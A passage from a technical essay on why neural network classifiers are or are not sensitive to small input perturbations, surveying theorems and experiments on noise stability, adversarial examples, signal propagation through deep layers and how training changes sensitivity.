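These are upper limits, so a high number doesn't prove that a class is stable. But some classes come fairly close to the limits. An AND of 7 inputs has a volume below 1%, and about 70% of its members (0.95⁷) stay in the class after 10% of the bits are redrawn. An AND of 20 inputs keeps about 36%, and an AND of 200 keeps about one in 28,000. Ordinary rarity therefore doesn't imply fragility. The theorem forces a class to lose nearly all its members only when its volume is extremely small relative to the amount of noise.

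O'Donnell and Tan prove the case ρ = 1/3, where the limit is √p, and the same idea works for other values. Two strings with correlation 1/3 can be made by independently adding milder noise (of correlation 1/√3) to one hidden string twice. For a given hidden string, let q be the probability that the milder noise gives a string in the class. Both strings are then in the class with probability q². The average of q over all hidden strings is p, so the average of q² would be p² if q were the same for every hidden string, and p if q were always 0 or 1. Noise blurs the class, which keeps q from always being 0 or 1, and an inequality known as hypercontractivity limits the average of q² to at most p^(3/2). Dividing by p, the probability that the first string is in the class, gives a limit of √p on the probability that the second string is in the class when the first is.

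The kind of class whose members are most likely to stay in it after a perturbation depends on the class's volume. Yu (2020), in *Edge-Isoperimetric Inequalities and Ball-Noise Stability*, reports that ANDs are the most stable classes at volumes of one half and one quarter. For classes whose volume shrinks exponentially as n grows, Hamming balls are the most stable, up to factors too small to affect the exponential rate. A Hamming ball is the set of all strings within a certain number of flips of a central string.

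The bright images form a Hamming ball centred on the all-white image. If noise redraws 10% of the pixels, a randomly chosen bright image stays bright only about once in 100 million tries, but the all-white image leaves the class less than once in ten million. The theorem applies to the average over all members, and nearly all of them lie at the ball's edge. If the images people show to a network are more like the centre than like a typical member, they can be very stable even though their class is tiny.

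### The hand images again

Ruffini's template generates 2³⁸⁴ hand images on a plain background, so this exact set has a volume of 2 to the power −23,999,616.

If the noise redraws one bit in 100,000, it affects about 240 bits and changes about 120 of them. The exponent (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) is 0.000005, so by Theorem 2 the probability of staying in the exact set is at most about 2⁻¹²⁰. That is not far from the probability that the noise changes nothing, about 2⁻¹⁷³. For this set, the theorem's bound is accurate even for tiny disturbances.

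A useful hand recogniser would still classify the noisy picture as a hand, because only about 120 of the picture's million pixels are out of place and anyone looking at it would still see a hand. The region that the recogniser classifies as "hand" must therefore be far larger than the set of images the template generates.

How much larger the region must be depends on what the recogniser has to tolerate. For the recogniser to keep its answer on just half of the noisy versions of one hand image, the region must contain about 2²²⁸⁰ images around that hand alone, compared with 2³⁸⁴ in the whole exact set. That is still a negligible share of the input space.

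A stricter requirement is that the whole region be stable, so that 99% of its members stay in it after the same noise. By small-set expansion, such a region must have a volume of at least 2⁻²⁹⁰⁰. By comparison, a rule that fixes a tenth of the pixels exactly is an AND of 2.4 million bits, and only six in a million of its members would still satisfy it after the noise. A recogniser that met the stricter requirement would have to accept a wide range of patterns, most of which would probably not look like hands.

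Ruffini's volume argument does not distinguish these larger regions from the exact set.

### Looking for the worst change

Everything so far concerns random noise. Other results use similar geometry to show that inputs lie close to the boundary, so a small, well-chosen disturbance can change their class. These results rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in high dimensions nearly all points lie close to any set that isn't too small.

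Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove such a theorem for inputs on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. They assume that the classifier assigns the class in question to at most half of the sphere, and that the density of the class's inputs is nowhere more than V times the uniform density. The classifier can otherwise be almost any function. If someone draws an input from the class, then with probability at least about

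1 − 0.63 × V × e^(−nε²/2)

the classifier either gets it wrong already or gives a different answer to some point within a distance ε along the surface.

The proof starts from the set of points that the classifier assigns to other classes, which covers at least half the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, no set of that size expands more slowly than a half-sphere, so expanding this set by ε in every direction leaves at most about 0.63 × e^(−nε²/2) of the sphere uncovered. Only inputs in the uncovered part are both correctly classified and safe from disturbances of size ε. Since the density never exceeds V times the uniform density, the chance of drawing such an input is at most V times the uncovered fraction of the sphere.

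Suppose a class's inputs are spread evenly over half of a unit sphere in 784 dimensions, so that V is 2. Then at least 97% of them are misclassified or within 0.1 of another class.

The guarantee is weaker for rare classes, because inputs packed into a small area can lie far from every boundary if the classifier assigns a large area around them to their class. If a class's inputs occupy a share p of the sphere, V is at least 1/p. With p = 2⁻²⁰⁰ and 784 dimensions, the formula gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative, unless ε exceeds 0.59, an angle of 34 degrees. The theorem is therefore strongest for widely spread inputs, the opposite of Ruffini's emphasis.

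Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for the cube. This guarantee again depends on the maximum density of the class, according to the University of Maryland's page *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* Shafahi and colleagues found guarantees harder to obtain on the cube than on the sphere when the perturbation is limited by the largest change it makes to any single pixel.

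*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises related theorems by Fawzi and colleagues and by Mahloujifar and colleagues. They show that if a classifier divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few parts, each with non-negligible volume, most points are close to a point in another part. The theorems therefore imply that common classes, like small ones, are fragile in the worst case.

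Rarity does add some fragility if the inputs are spread evenly over the region that the network assigns to the class. In 784 dimensions, at least half the inputs in a region that fills half the sphere lie within about 0.024 of the boundary. For a region that fills a millionth of the sphere, this distance is about 0.005, so cutting the volume by a factor of 500,000 brings the boundary only about five times closer.

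A small set can also make the points outside it vulnerable. Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, try to explain how the set of inputs that a model misclassifies can be very small while most inputs are still very close to it. On the sphere in 784 dimensions, any error set with a volume of 1% comes within 0.083 of at least half of all points. Reducing the errors to one in a million raises this distance only to about 0.17.

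*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates arguments like this one, which need a classifier that makes some errors, from bounds that hold for every classifier because of the problem's geometry. Arguments that need errors can't apply to Ruffini's network, which makes none.

A set can also be so small that a random image is usually far from it. For example, a random image of 24 million bits differs from even the nearest of the 2³⁸⁴ exact hand images in about 11.9 million bits, almost as many as the 12 million by which two random images differ on average.

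### How large a network's classes are

Applying any of these bounds to a particular network requires the volume of the region that the network itself assigns to each class. Large volumes are easy to estimate by running the network on uniformly random inputs and counting how often it outputs each class. A million inputs are enough to measure a volume of 1% to within about 0.02 percentage points. But this method can't distinguish a volume of 2⁻²⁰⁰ from zero, and small-set expansion gives its strongest predictions for volumes of that size.

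The average class volume follows from the number of classes, without any measurement. A classifier with 1,000 classes assigns every input to one of them, so the average is exactly one in 1,000. For a class of that volume, small-set expansion implies that at most 70% of the members stay in the class after noise redraws 10% of the bits. Individual volumes can be far from this average, as in the random networks of De Palma and colleagues, where one class tends to take most of the space.

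### Inputs and noise that the bounds do not cover

The bounds above for bit strings assume that all strings are equally likely and that redrawn bits come from a fair coin. Real images are far from uniformly distributed. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, most pixels are background.

The argument depends on the assumption that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose instead that each bit equals 1 with probability 0.001, and that the noise redraws bits from this same distribution. The class of strings whose first bit is 1 then has probability 0.001. If the noise redraws 10% of the bits, a member stays in the class 90% of the time, well above the 70% that small-set expansion would allow for a class this rare if the bits were unbiased. Making 1s rarer can make the class as improbable as we like, and it will still keep 90% of its members.

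Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues (2021), in *Global hypercontractivity and its applications*, rule out such exceptions by requiring a class to be global, meaning that setting a small number of bits to 1 never makes membership likely. Rare global classes are sensitive to noise even when the bits are lopsided. The class in the example isn't global, since setting one bit to 1 guarantees membership. By analogy, a class that is rare because its members have one unusual feature could be quite stable, more so than a class that depends on many features at once.

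The kind of noise matters even when all strings are equally likely. For example, flipping exactly one bit always changes a string's parity, while flipping exactly two never does. Yu compares independent noise with a disturbance chosen uniformly at random from all those that flip at most r bits. Almost all such disturbances flip close to r bits, whereas independent noise sometimes flips far fewer. For exponentially small classes and moderate noise, members of the most stable class can therefore remain in it exponentially more often under independent noise than under the uniformly chosen disturbance.

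In all these results, p is a share of the input space or, with lopsided coins, a probability under the distribution of inputs. None of them depends on how frequent the class is in the training set. Adding photographs of hands to a training set may change the region that the network classifies as "hand", but these theorems don't predict whether that region will grow or shrink.

The formulas also do not include depth or training. If input perturbations change the answers at different rates in deep and shallow networks, or in trained and random ones, the difference must come from the regions the networks assign to each class. The geometry of small sets does not predict how those regions differ.

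## The argument that each added layer multiplies a disturbance

The multiplication argument starts from the network's layers rather than from the geometry of small sets. A change to the input changes the first layer's output, which changes the second layer's output, and so on up to the logits. Because these effects multiply, a deep network lengthens a disturbance a lot if every layer lengthens it a little, and leaves hardly any of it if every layer shortens it a little.

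Petersen and Zech's bound multiplies together the largest stretch each layer could produce, but few disturbances are stretched that much at every layer. For a wide network with random weights, one can calculate the typical stretch instead.

### The growth factor

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) calculated this typical stretch in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. In their networks, each unit takes inputs from N units in the previous layer, and each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/N. Dividing by N keeps a unit's summed input from growing with layer width. This section calls σ² the "weight variance".

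Suppose a disturbance changes the sum that unit j computes by a small amount uⱼ. The unit's output then changes by uⱼ times sⱼ, the slope of the activation function at that point. A unit in the next layer multiplies these changes by its own weights and adds them up. Because the weights are independent and average zero, the cross terms cancel on average, so the expected square of the unit's change is

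(σ²/N) × the sum of sⱼ²uⱼ² over all j.

The next layer has N units, so its expected squared change is N times as large, and the N cancels. If the direction of the disturbance has nothing to do with which units have steep slopes, what remains is the squared length of the old disturbance multiplied by

χ = weight variance × mean squared slope.

For example, a weight variance of 2 and a mean squared slope of 0.55 give a χ (chi) of 1.1. In a wide layer the averages are almost exact, so every layer multiplies the squared length by nearly the same number. Small differences in χ matter little in a network of five layers and a great deal in one of fifty:

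| χ | Length after 5 layers | Length after 50 layers | Squared length after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.27 | 10.8 | 117 |

Poole and colleagues call a network ordered when χ is below 1 and chaotic when χ is above 1. A network with χ equal to 1 is critical. The logarithm of χ is closely related to the Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate physicists use to identify chaos. Researchers have since measured this exponent in trained networks.

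In a chaotic network, a disturbance stops growing once it is no longer small. Poole and colleagues studied this by tracking the correlation c between the signals that two inputs produce in the same layer. When both signals have the same length, the squared distance between them is proportional to 1 − c, and while c is close to 1, each layer multiplies 1 − c by χ. In an ordered network, c therefore rises towards 1, and even inputs that started far apart end up producing nearly the same signal. In a chaotic network, c settles at a lower value, and with large enough weights the two signals end up unrelated.

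In simulations with 1,000 tanh units per layer, the length of a signal settled within about 4 layers, while correlations between signals took about 20. Since all signals settle at the same length, the mean squared slope of the activation function, and therefore χ, is the same for every input. The argument therefore predicts no difference between rare and common classes. It also conflicts with Ruffini's conclusion that disturbances spread only in trained networks, because chaotic random networks amplify small disturbances. Even the coin-tossing networks that Ruffini assumed would pass on half of all disturbances.

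Poole and colleagues also argue that shallow networks can't match this growth. They sent a circle of inputs through random networks and found that, in the chaotic regime, the length of the resulting curve grew exponentially with depth. In a network with one hidden layer and a bounded activation function such as tanh, the curve's length is at most proportional to the number of units, whatever the weights. But this theorem limits the curve's total length, not its steepness at any one point, so large weights can also make a network sensitive at a given input. For example, the output of a single tanh unit with a weight of one million goes from nearly −1 to nearly 1 within a few millionths of its threshold.

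### Very deep networks have to start near the critical point

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that the same factor, χ, governs the gradients used in training. The gradient for a weight in an early layer measures how a small change to that weight affects the loss after passing through the later layers. The gradient's expected square is multiplied by χ for each layer the change crosses. Gradients in the early layers therefore vanish in ordered networks, explode in chaotic ones and stay stable at the critical point. Measurements on random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, using MNIST images, agreed with this prediction over many orders of magnitude.

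In the ordered regime, the squared distance between the signals of two similar inputs falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/|ln χ| layers, which is 9.5 layers when χ is 0.9. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated this depth scale, and its counterpart for chaotic networks, over a range of weight variances. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Training succeeded when the network was no deeper than about six times its depth scale, or roughly 57 layers when χ is 0.9.

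A plain network with hundreds of layers that starts far inside the chaotic regime amplifies disturbances enormously, but it doesn't learn, so comparisons of trained networks leave it out. The very deep plain networks that do learn start close to χ = 1, where the multiplication argument predicts little growth. Training then changes the weights, so the calculation for random weights no longer applies.

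Only the layers between a disturbance and the output multiply it. Schoenholz and colleagues point out that changing a weight amounts to changing the sums in its layer, so the same rule applies to weight changes. In a 50-layer network with χ at 1.1, a change that enters 10 layers before the end grows in length by a factor of 1.6, compared with 10.8 for one that crosses all 50.

Dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units, adds a new disturbance at every layer. Two passes of the same input diverge because each pass loses different units, and no choice of weights makes the two signals converge completely. In the experiments, switching off 1% of the units reduced the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

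### Absolute and relative sensitivity

Schoenholz and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover ReLU networks, because a ReLU's output has no upper limit and signal lengths may never settle. The growth factor, χ, is still easy to find for ReLU. In a random network without biases, about half the units are on, with slope 1, and the rest are off, with slope 0. The mean squared slope is therefore ½, and χ is half the weight variance.

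Two common ways to set the starting weights differ only in this variance. He initialisation sets it to 2, so χ is 1, and LeCun initialisation sets it to 1, so χ is ½. Over 50 layers, a network with LeCun initialisation therefore shrinks the length of a disturbance by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

Shrinking a disturbance at each layer doesn't make a network more robust if the signal shrinks by the same factor. Dividing every weight in a 50-layer He network without biases by √2 turns it into a LeCun network. Scaling down a ReLU's input scales down its output by the same factor, so every logit falls by a factor of about 34 million. The Jacobian shrinks by the same factor, but the decision boundary and the flip rates stay the same, as in the earlier example of rescaled logits.

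Absolute sensitivity is the change in the output per unit of disturbance, and relative sensitivity compares that change with the size of the output. Scaling all the outputs by the same positive factor doesn't change the predicted class, so only relative sensitivity matters for whether a disturbance changes the prediction. Depth can lower absolute sensitivity just by shrinking the outputs, so this has to be ruled out before concluding that depth makes a network stable.

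The same mistake is possible with tanh networks. Poole and colleagues found that networks without biases and with a weight variance below 1 shrink all inputs towards zero, and *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) restates the result. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so signals and disturbances shrink together and the ratio between them hardly changes. In an ordered network with biases, however, the biases keep the signal at a fixed length while the differences between inputs die out. This lowers relative sensitivity, but it also makes the network useless because every input ends up with the same output.

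Flip rates avoid the problem of scale. Li and Saad (2020), in *Large deviation analysis of function sensitivity in random deep neural networks*, studied random networks whose inputs and final outputs are all +1 or −1. Some had ReLU units in the hidden layers, and others had sign units, which output only +1 or −1. Li and Saad give formulas for how the similarity of two inputs changes from layer to layer. Applied to inputs with 5% of their bits flipped, the formulas give these flip rates for a very wide network:

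| Layers of weights | Sign units | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 25% | 14% |
| 5 | 43% | 12% |
| 10 | 49% | 10% |
| 50 | 50% | 4% |

When a sign unit is close to its threshold, even a tiny disturbance can flip its output, so χ, the growth factor for tiny disturbances, is effectively infinite. After ten layers, a network of these units comes close to the coin-tossing behaviour that Ruffini attributed to random networks in general. With ReLU units, depth has the opposite effect, even though the starting weights keep the signal at a constant size. The disturbance here is large enough to switch units on and off, and χ does not account for this switching.

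Deep random ReLU networks make even unrelated inputs more alike, which is why De Palma and colleagues found that they put most inputs into one class. The falling flip rate in the ReLU column is therefore not a sign of useful stability. Li and Saad describe these networks as tending to lose the structure of the input, but leave open how training changes this.

### Kenway's argument for trained networks

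Kenway (2018), in *Vulnerability of Deep Learning*, applies the multiplication argument to trained networks with the renormalisation group, which physicists use to describe a material at coarser and coarser scales. At each step, some microscopic details fade from the description while a few grow to dominate it. Kenway treats each layer of a network as one such step.

The networks he considers are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has two layers of units joined by weights and assigns a probability to every combination of their values. For a given input, each layer of the stack has a probability distribution over the values of its units. Numbers called couplings describe this distribution, and the couplings of one layer determine those of the next. An input thus traces a path through the space of possible couplings as it passes through the layers.

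Kenway's key assumption is that training makes these paths converge. In a deep enough stack, all inputs that should have the same output approach the same fixed point, and each distinct output has its own. A fixed point is a set of couplings that further layers leave unchanged. Near a fixed point, each layer multiplies any deviation from it by a matrix. Each layer scales a deviation along an eigenvector of this matrix by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the deviation shrinks if the eigenvalue is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A growing deviation eventually moves the path toward a different fixed point, and the network gives the wrong answer.

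An eigenvalue of 1.2, for instance, multiplies a deviation by about 9,100 over 50 layers. One such direction can be enough to make a disturbance grow, even if all the others shrink. If one of 1,000 perpendicular directions has an eigenvalue of 1.2 and the rest have 0.8, the average squared stretch of a random disturbance is 0.64 per layer, well inside the ordered regime. Yet over 50 layers the disturbance grows roughly 290-fold, because its small component along the growing direction soon outweighs the others. Multiplying the average over those layers would wrongly predict that the disturbance shrinks to about one part in 70,000 of its original length.

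Near Kenway's fixed point, the same direction grows at every step. Random layers don't behave like this, because each one mixes the directions afresh. If successive layers of a trained network stretch the same directions, the growth factor χ can therefore badly underestimate how far disturbances spread.

A trained network may not have such a direction. Kenway notes that having several classes, and so several fixed points, doesn't imply that any fixed point has a growing direction. If none does, the network misclassifies only inputs near the border between two classes, which a person would also find ambiguous. Elsewhere he attributes vulnerability directly to depth, which goes further than his argument supports, because added layers would shrink disturbances if every eigenvalue were below 1.

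Growing directions are also hard to reconcile with the assumption that paths converge. An input can stay near a fixed point with an eigenvalue of 1.2 for 50 layers only if its initial deviation in that direction is less than about one part in 9,100. Ordinary variation between photographs of the same object would probably exceed this. Training would have to remove the deviation almost perfectly for every familiar input while leaving the network sensitive to slightly different ones. This may be possible, but Kenway assumes convergence without explaining how training would achieve it.

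Kenway proposes a test that could show whether the layers of a particular network multiply a disturbance. One can estimate the matrix near a fixed point from sampled values of the hidden units and look for eigenvalues above 1. Combining the matrices of all the layers then gives the change to the input that affects the output most. Kenway calls the computations fairly demanding and reports no experiments. His stacks also learn one layer at a time, whereas gradient descent normally adjusts all layers together. Normal training does not require successive layers to apply similar transformations or to approach a fixed point.

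### Theorems for networks whose weights barely move

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, prove results that cover training, but mostly "lazy" training, in which the weights end up very close to their random starting values. A very wide network can still fit its training data this way, because tiny changes to a huge number of weights add up to a large change in the output. Its Jacobian then stays close to its initial value, so calculations for random networks remain useful.

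Their measure is the average change in the output, according to the Jacobian, when a random disturbance moves the input within a small ball, divided by the ball's radius. A higher value means a more sensitive network. For ReLU networks with L layers of weights, they prove an upper bound of the form

(drift term + starting term) × γ^(L−2).

Here γ, the square root of χ, is the stretch in length per layer at the start of training. The starting term describes the random network before training. The drift term accounts for the small movement of the weights during training and depends on depth and width.

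Whether depth raises or lowers the bound depends on how the weights are initialised. With LeCun initialisation, γ is about 0.71, so the bound falls exponentially as layers are added, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth helps. With He initialisation, γ is 1 and the bound rises with depth, though only polynomially, so they conclude that depth is harmful. If γ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially.

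The predicted harm from depth under He initialisation comes entirely from the drift term. For an MNIST classifier with 1,000 units per hidden layer, the formula gives about 0.12 for 5 layers and 13 for 10 layers, up to an unspecified constant. The starting term contributes 0.11 in both cases. The increase comes from the proof's upper bound on how much training can change the Jacobian, which may be larger than the actual change. If the network's width is much greater than the cube of its depth, the drift term is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no harm from depth.

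An upper bound that rises with depth doesn't show that sensitivity rises. For one common initialisation with γ equal to 1, Zhu and colleagues compare their bound with earlier ones from Huang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, converted to the same measure. Of the earlier bounds, the first almost triples with every added layer, while the second grows polynomially. The networks are the same, so much of the difference must come from the proofs.

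The benefit under LeCun initialisation is misleading when measured in absolute terms, because the change in the output shrinks along with the output itself. Zhu and colleagues note that signals lose half their energy in every ReLU layer, which makes deep LeCun networks hard to train. They describe the choice of initialisation as a trade-off between robustness and ease of training.

Successful training limits this benefit further. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the Jacobian at an input by that input gives the output. The theorem assumes inputs of length 1. If the network has learned to output labels of length 1, its Jacobian must stretch some direction by a factor of at least 1 at every training image it has fitted. With 784 pixels, the average sensitivity to random disturbances at those images is then at least about 0.03, whatever the depth. For a very wide LeCun network with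 50 layers, the formula gives an upper bound of about seven billionths, again up to a constant. Training such a network to fit its labels must therefore move the weights too far for the theorem to apply.

In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues found both trends in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384 units. Under their measure, sensitivity rose with depth after He initialisation and fell with depth after LeCun initialisation. These results are better evidence than the bounds, but the measure is still absolute. It isn't compared with the size of the logits, so the results can't show whether deeper networks change their predictions more easily.

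The theorems cover little beyond lazy training. One shows that the weights of a deep network move far from their starting values when those values are extremely small, but it doesn't bound sensitivity. Another bounds sensitivity when the weights move a lot, but only early in training and only for networks with two layers of weights. This bound falls as the network gets wider, but it has no implications for depth because the number of layers is fixed.

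## The argument that training makes networks stable around familiar inputs

Lazy training is a special case. Most useful networks learn by moving their weights a long way, which should make them more stable. No new photograph of a panda matches a training photograph pixel for pixel, so a classifier that labels new photographs correctly must give the same answer across many small differences in lighting, position and camera noise. If gradient descent finds such a classifier, the trained network will respond little to these differences.

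Similarly, Novak and colleagues argue that a small change to a natural image should rarely change its label. This claim is much easier to defend than one about how many parameters the right classification rule should have, or how short its description should be. They expect the same to hold for many other perceptual tasks, but warn against assuming it for problems such as weather forecasting.

This argument applies only to the differences that occur among realistic images. It doesn't cover inputs far from the data or patterns of pixel changes that no camera produces, so experiments have to measure whether trained networks are also stable under random noise.

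### Sensitivity near the data and away from it

Novak and colleagues trained 128 ReLU networks on MNIST, each with 20 layers of 200 units. They moved the input around closed loops and recorded the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged over the networks. Some loops were random ellipses, which almost certainly pass nowhere near a digit. Others were ellipses through three training images, either of the same digit or of different digits.

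The norm stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses. Along the others, it dropped sharply near each training image and rose in between, more so between different digits than between examples of the same digit. The rate at which hidden units switched on or off followed the same pattern. The researchers also mapped where units in the last hidden layer of a 15-layer network switched, before and after training. After training, the training images lay in areas with relatively few switches.

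Most of their other experiments compare trained networks with one another. In one set, they trained pairs of networks that differed in one way, and for most of these comparisons they kept only pairs in which both networks fitted all the CIFAR-10 training images. Networks trained on the true labels had smaller Jacobian norms than networks trained on random labels. Norms were also smaller in networks with ReLU units than in those with a saturating activation function, and smaller in networks trained on small batches than in those trained on the whole dataset at once. Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images reduced the norm too. In each case, the change that lowered the norm also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

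The largest experiment involved 335,671 networks with between 2 and 65 layers and between 1 and 65,536 units per layer. Among the networks that fitted their training data (2,160 for CIFAR-10 and 2,097 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes), those with a smaller Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller accuracy gap. The number of switches did not predict the gap, because larger networks have more units that can switch. The best network for CIFAR-10 had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Novak and colleagues conjecture that large networks have more stable solutions, while small ones need extreme weights to fit the data.

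These results show that networks that generalise well are less sensitive than networks that generalise badly. The evidence for the separate claim that training lowers a network's sensitivity comes mainly from the loops and the map of switches.

### How confidence flattens the Jacobian

The Jacobian in these experiments is that of the softmax probabilities, which respond less and less to the logits as confidence rises. With two classes, the slope of the leading class's probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of its lead in logits. The table shows what happens if the lead changes by 1 for every unit the input moves:

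| Probability of the leading class | Slope of that probability | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

Between the last two rows, the distance to the boundary doubles while the Jacobian of the probabilities shrinks a thousandfold. A confident prediction is harder to overturn when the logits are equally steep, but this Jacobian greatly exaggerates the difference.

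Training pushes the probabilities at the training images towards 1, so this Jacobian would drop near those images even if the slopes of the logits were the same everywhere. Novak and colleagues derive nearly this result in an appendix. They assume that the slopes of the logits vary little between classes and inputs, and conclude that the Jacobian for the correct class is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of the correct class. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, measurements on 1,000 test images followed the formula closely.

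The formula also explains why the test images with the largest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, even though confident mistakes have tiny norms. The norm is largest when p is near one half, where the network is undecided and often wrong. For a single image, the norm therefore mostly reflects how uncertain the prediction is.

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, raise this objection and measure sensitivity before the softmax rather than after it. They add Gaussian noise to the input and calculate the variance of the resulting change in the logits, averaged over the classes. For four convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10, this variance had a correlation of 0.65 with the test loss, compared with 0.38 when measured after the softmax. The Jacobian norm's correlation with the test loss was 0.41 before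 the softmax and 0.12 after it.

Novak and colleagues had found the opposite, that the logit version predicted test performance less well. Part of the disagreement may arise because Novak and colleagues were trying to predict the gap in accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues were trying to predict the test loss, which depends on the scale of the logits. Forouzesh and colleagues note that dividing all the logits by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but divides the loss by about ten and their sensitivity measure by about a hundred. Differences in logit scale can therefore make loss and sensitivity rise and fall together in networks that classify equally well.

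In the few architectures they checked, sensitivity was practically the same on training images as on test images, so any stability the networks had was not limited to memorised examples. They also found that sensitivity measured before training predicted the loss after training, provided the starting weights came from a standard normal distribution. At least some of the differences between architectures therefore exist before training begins.

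The softmax does not affect the switch counts, so that part of Novak and colleagues' evidence still holds. However, few switches near an image mean only that the slopes rarely change there, and a function can be steep even where its slope is constant. Boundary distances are better evidence because neither confidence nor logit scale affects them. By that measure, the trained networks of De Palma and colleagues were more stable around correctly classified digits than around random strings.

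### Why noise fades in trained layers

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, avoid the softmax problem by measuring noise relative to the signal inside the network. They trained VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, to 92% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images. They then added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, scaled to 10% of that input's length. The relative error fell rapidly through the later layers, wherever they injected the noise.

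A single layer shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs stretches one direction tenfold and preserves lengths in the other 99. A signal of length 1 in the stretched direction leaves the layer with length 10. Random noise of length 0.1 has about 1% of its squared length in that direction, so it leaves with a length of about 0.14. The noise has grown, but its length has fallen from 10% of the signal's to 1.4%.

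The effect depends on the signal lying in a direction that the layer stretches strongly. Arora and colleagues define a layer's noise sensitivity at a signal x as the expected squared error in its output divided by the output's squared length, when every coordinate of x receives independent noise with a standard deviation equal to the length of x. For a layer with weight matrix M, this works out as

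(Frobenius norm of M)² × (length of x)² / (length of Mx)².

In the example, it is 1.99 for a signal in the stretched direction and 199 for one in any other direction. The "layer cushion" is one over the square root of this quantity, taken at the training input where the layer is most sensitive. A larger cushion means noise fades more.

In a random network, the weights have no relation to the signal, so a layer stretches signal and noise about equally. Li and Saad's formulas for wide random ReLU networks imply that noise of 10% would still be about 8% after 18 layers. Arora and colleagues found much larger cushions in a trained VGG-19 than in a randomly initialised one, especially from the eighth layer onwards.

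Training alone doesn't account for this stability, which also seems to require regularities in the data that the layers can align with. Arora and colleagues also trained AlexNet, a smaller convolutional network, once on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and once with shuffled labels. Both versions fitted every training image, but the first reached 77% accuracy on new images and the second just under 10%, about the same as guessing. The network trained on the true labels had larger cushions.

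Arora and colleagues use the fading of noise to explain why networks with more parameters than training examples can generalise. They compress each layer's weights by recording how strongly the weight matrix correlates with a limited number of random matrices, then rebuild the weights from those correlations. The errors in the rebuilt layer behave like Gaussian noise. If later layers shrink this noise, a rough description of the weights is enough to preserve the network's outputs. Short descriptions can specify only a limited number of networks, and when that number is small enough relative to the amount of training data, a network is unlikely to fit the data by luck.

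For VGG-19, the calculation reduced the twelfth layer's 2.36 million weights to about 23,000 effective parameters, or 1%. For the sixth layer, it gave nearly six times as many effective parameters as weights. These figures leave out constants and factors for depth, so they are useful only for comparing layers. The theorem also guarantees the performance of the compressed network, not of the original.

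If a network shrinks internal noise in the way the theorem requires, it has a much shorter approximate description. A network that cannot be shortened even approximately must therefore lack at least one of the required forms of stability. This partly supports Ruffini's view that compact networks are internally sensitive, but it also suggests that ordinary trained networks are not compact in that sense.

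Alignment protects only against noise spread equally across all directions. In the example, noise of length 0.1 in the stretched direction comes out of the layer with length 1, which is still 10% of the signal. A network can therefore be stable on average and still have adversarial examples, like the MNIST network of Szegedy and colleagues. Novak and colleagues distinguish average sensitivity from vulnerability to adversarial examples and study only the first. *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that image classifiers built as transformers, the newer architecture behind current language models, are vulnerable to adversarial attack, as convolutional networks are. It attributes some earlier findings of greater robustness to unfair comparisons.

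### Slopes usually grow during training

The strongest evidence against the claim that training lowers sensitivity comes from estimates of the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in the input space. Nobody can compute this constant exactly for a large network, so Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compute a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the largest singular value of the logit Jacobian across the training examples, and the upper bound is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers.

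They trained ReLU networks with 256 or 65,536 units per hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional relative of MNIST. The lower bound grew 63-fold in the narrower network and 40-fold in the wider one. They report the same upward trend in two much larger image classifiers, ResNet50 and a Vision Transformer, trained on ImageNet.

Some growth in sensitivity is unavoidable. Suppose two training images from different classes lie a distance of 10 apart, and the trained network gives each correct class a probability of 99.9%. Along the line between them, the difference between the two classes' logits must go from +6.9 to −6.9, so its slope must reach a magnitude of at least 1.38 somewhere. An untrained network has no such minimum, because its logits don't have to separate the two images. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, also encourages growth because it keeps falling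 as the logits grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with a squared-error loss, whose targets are fixed.

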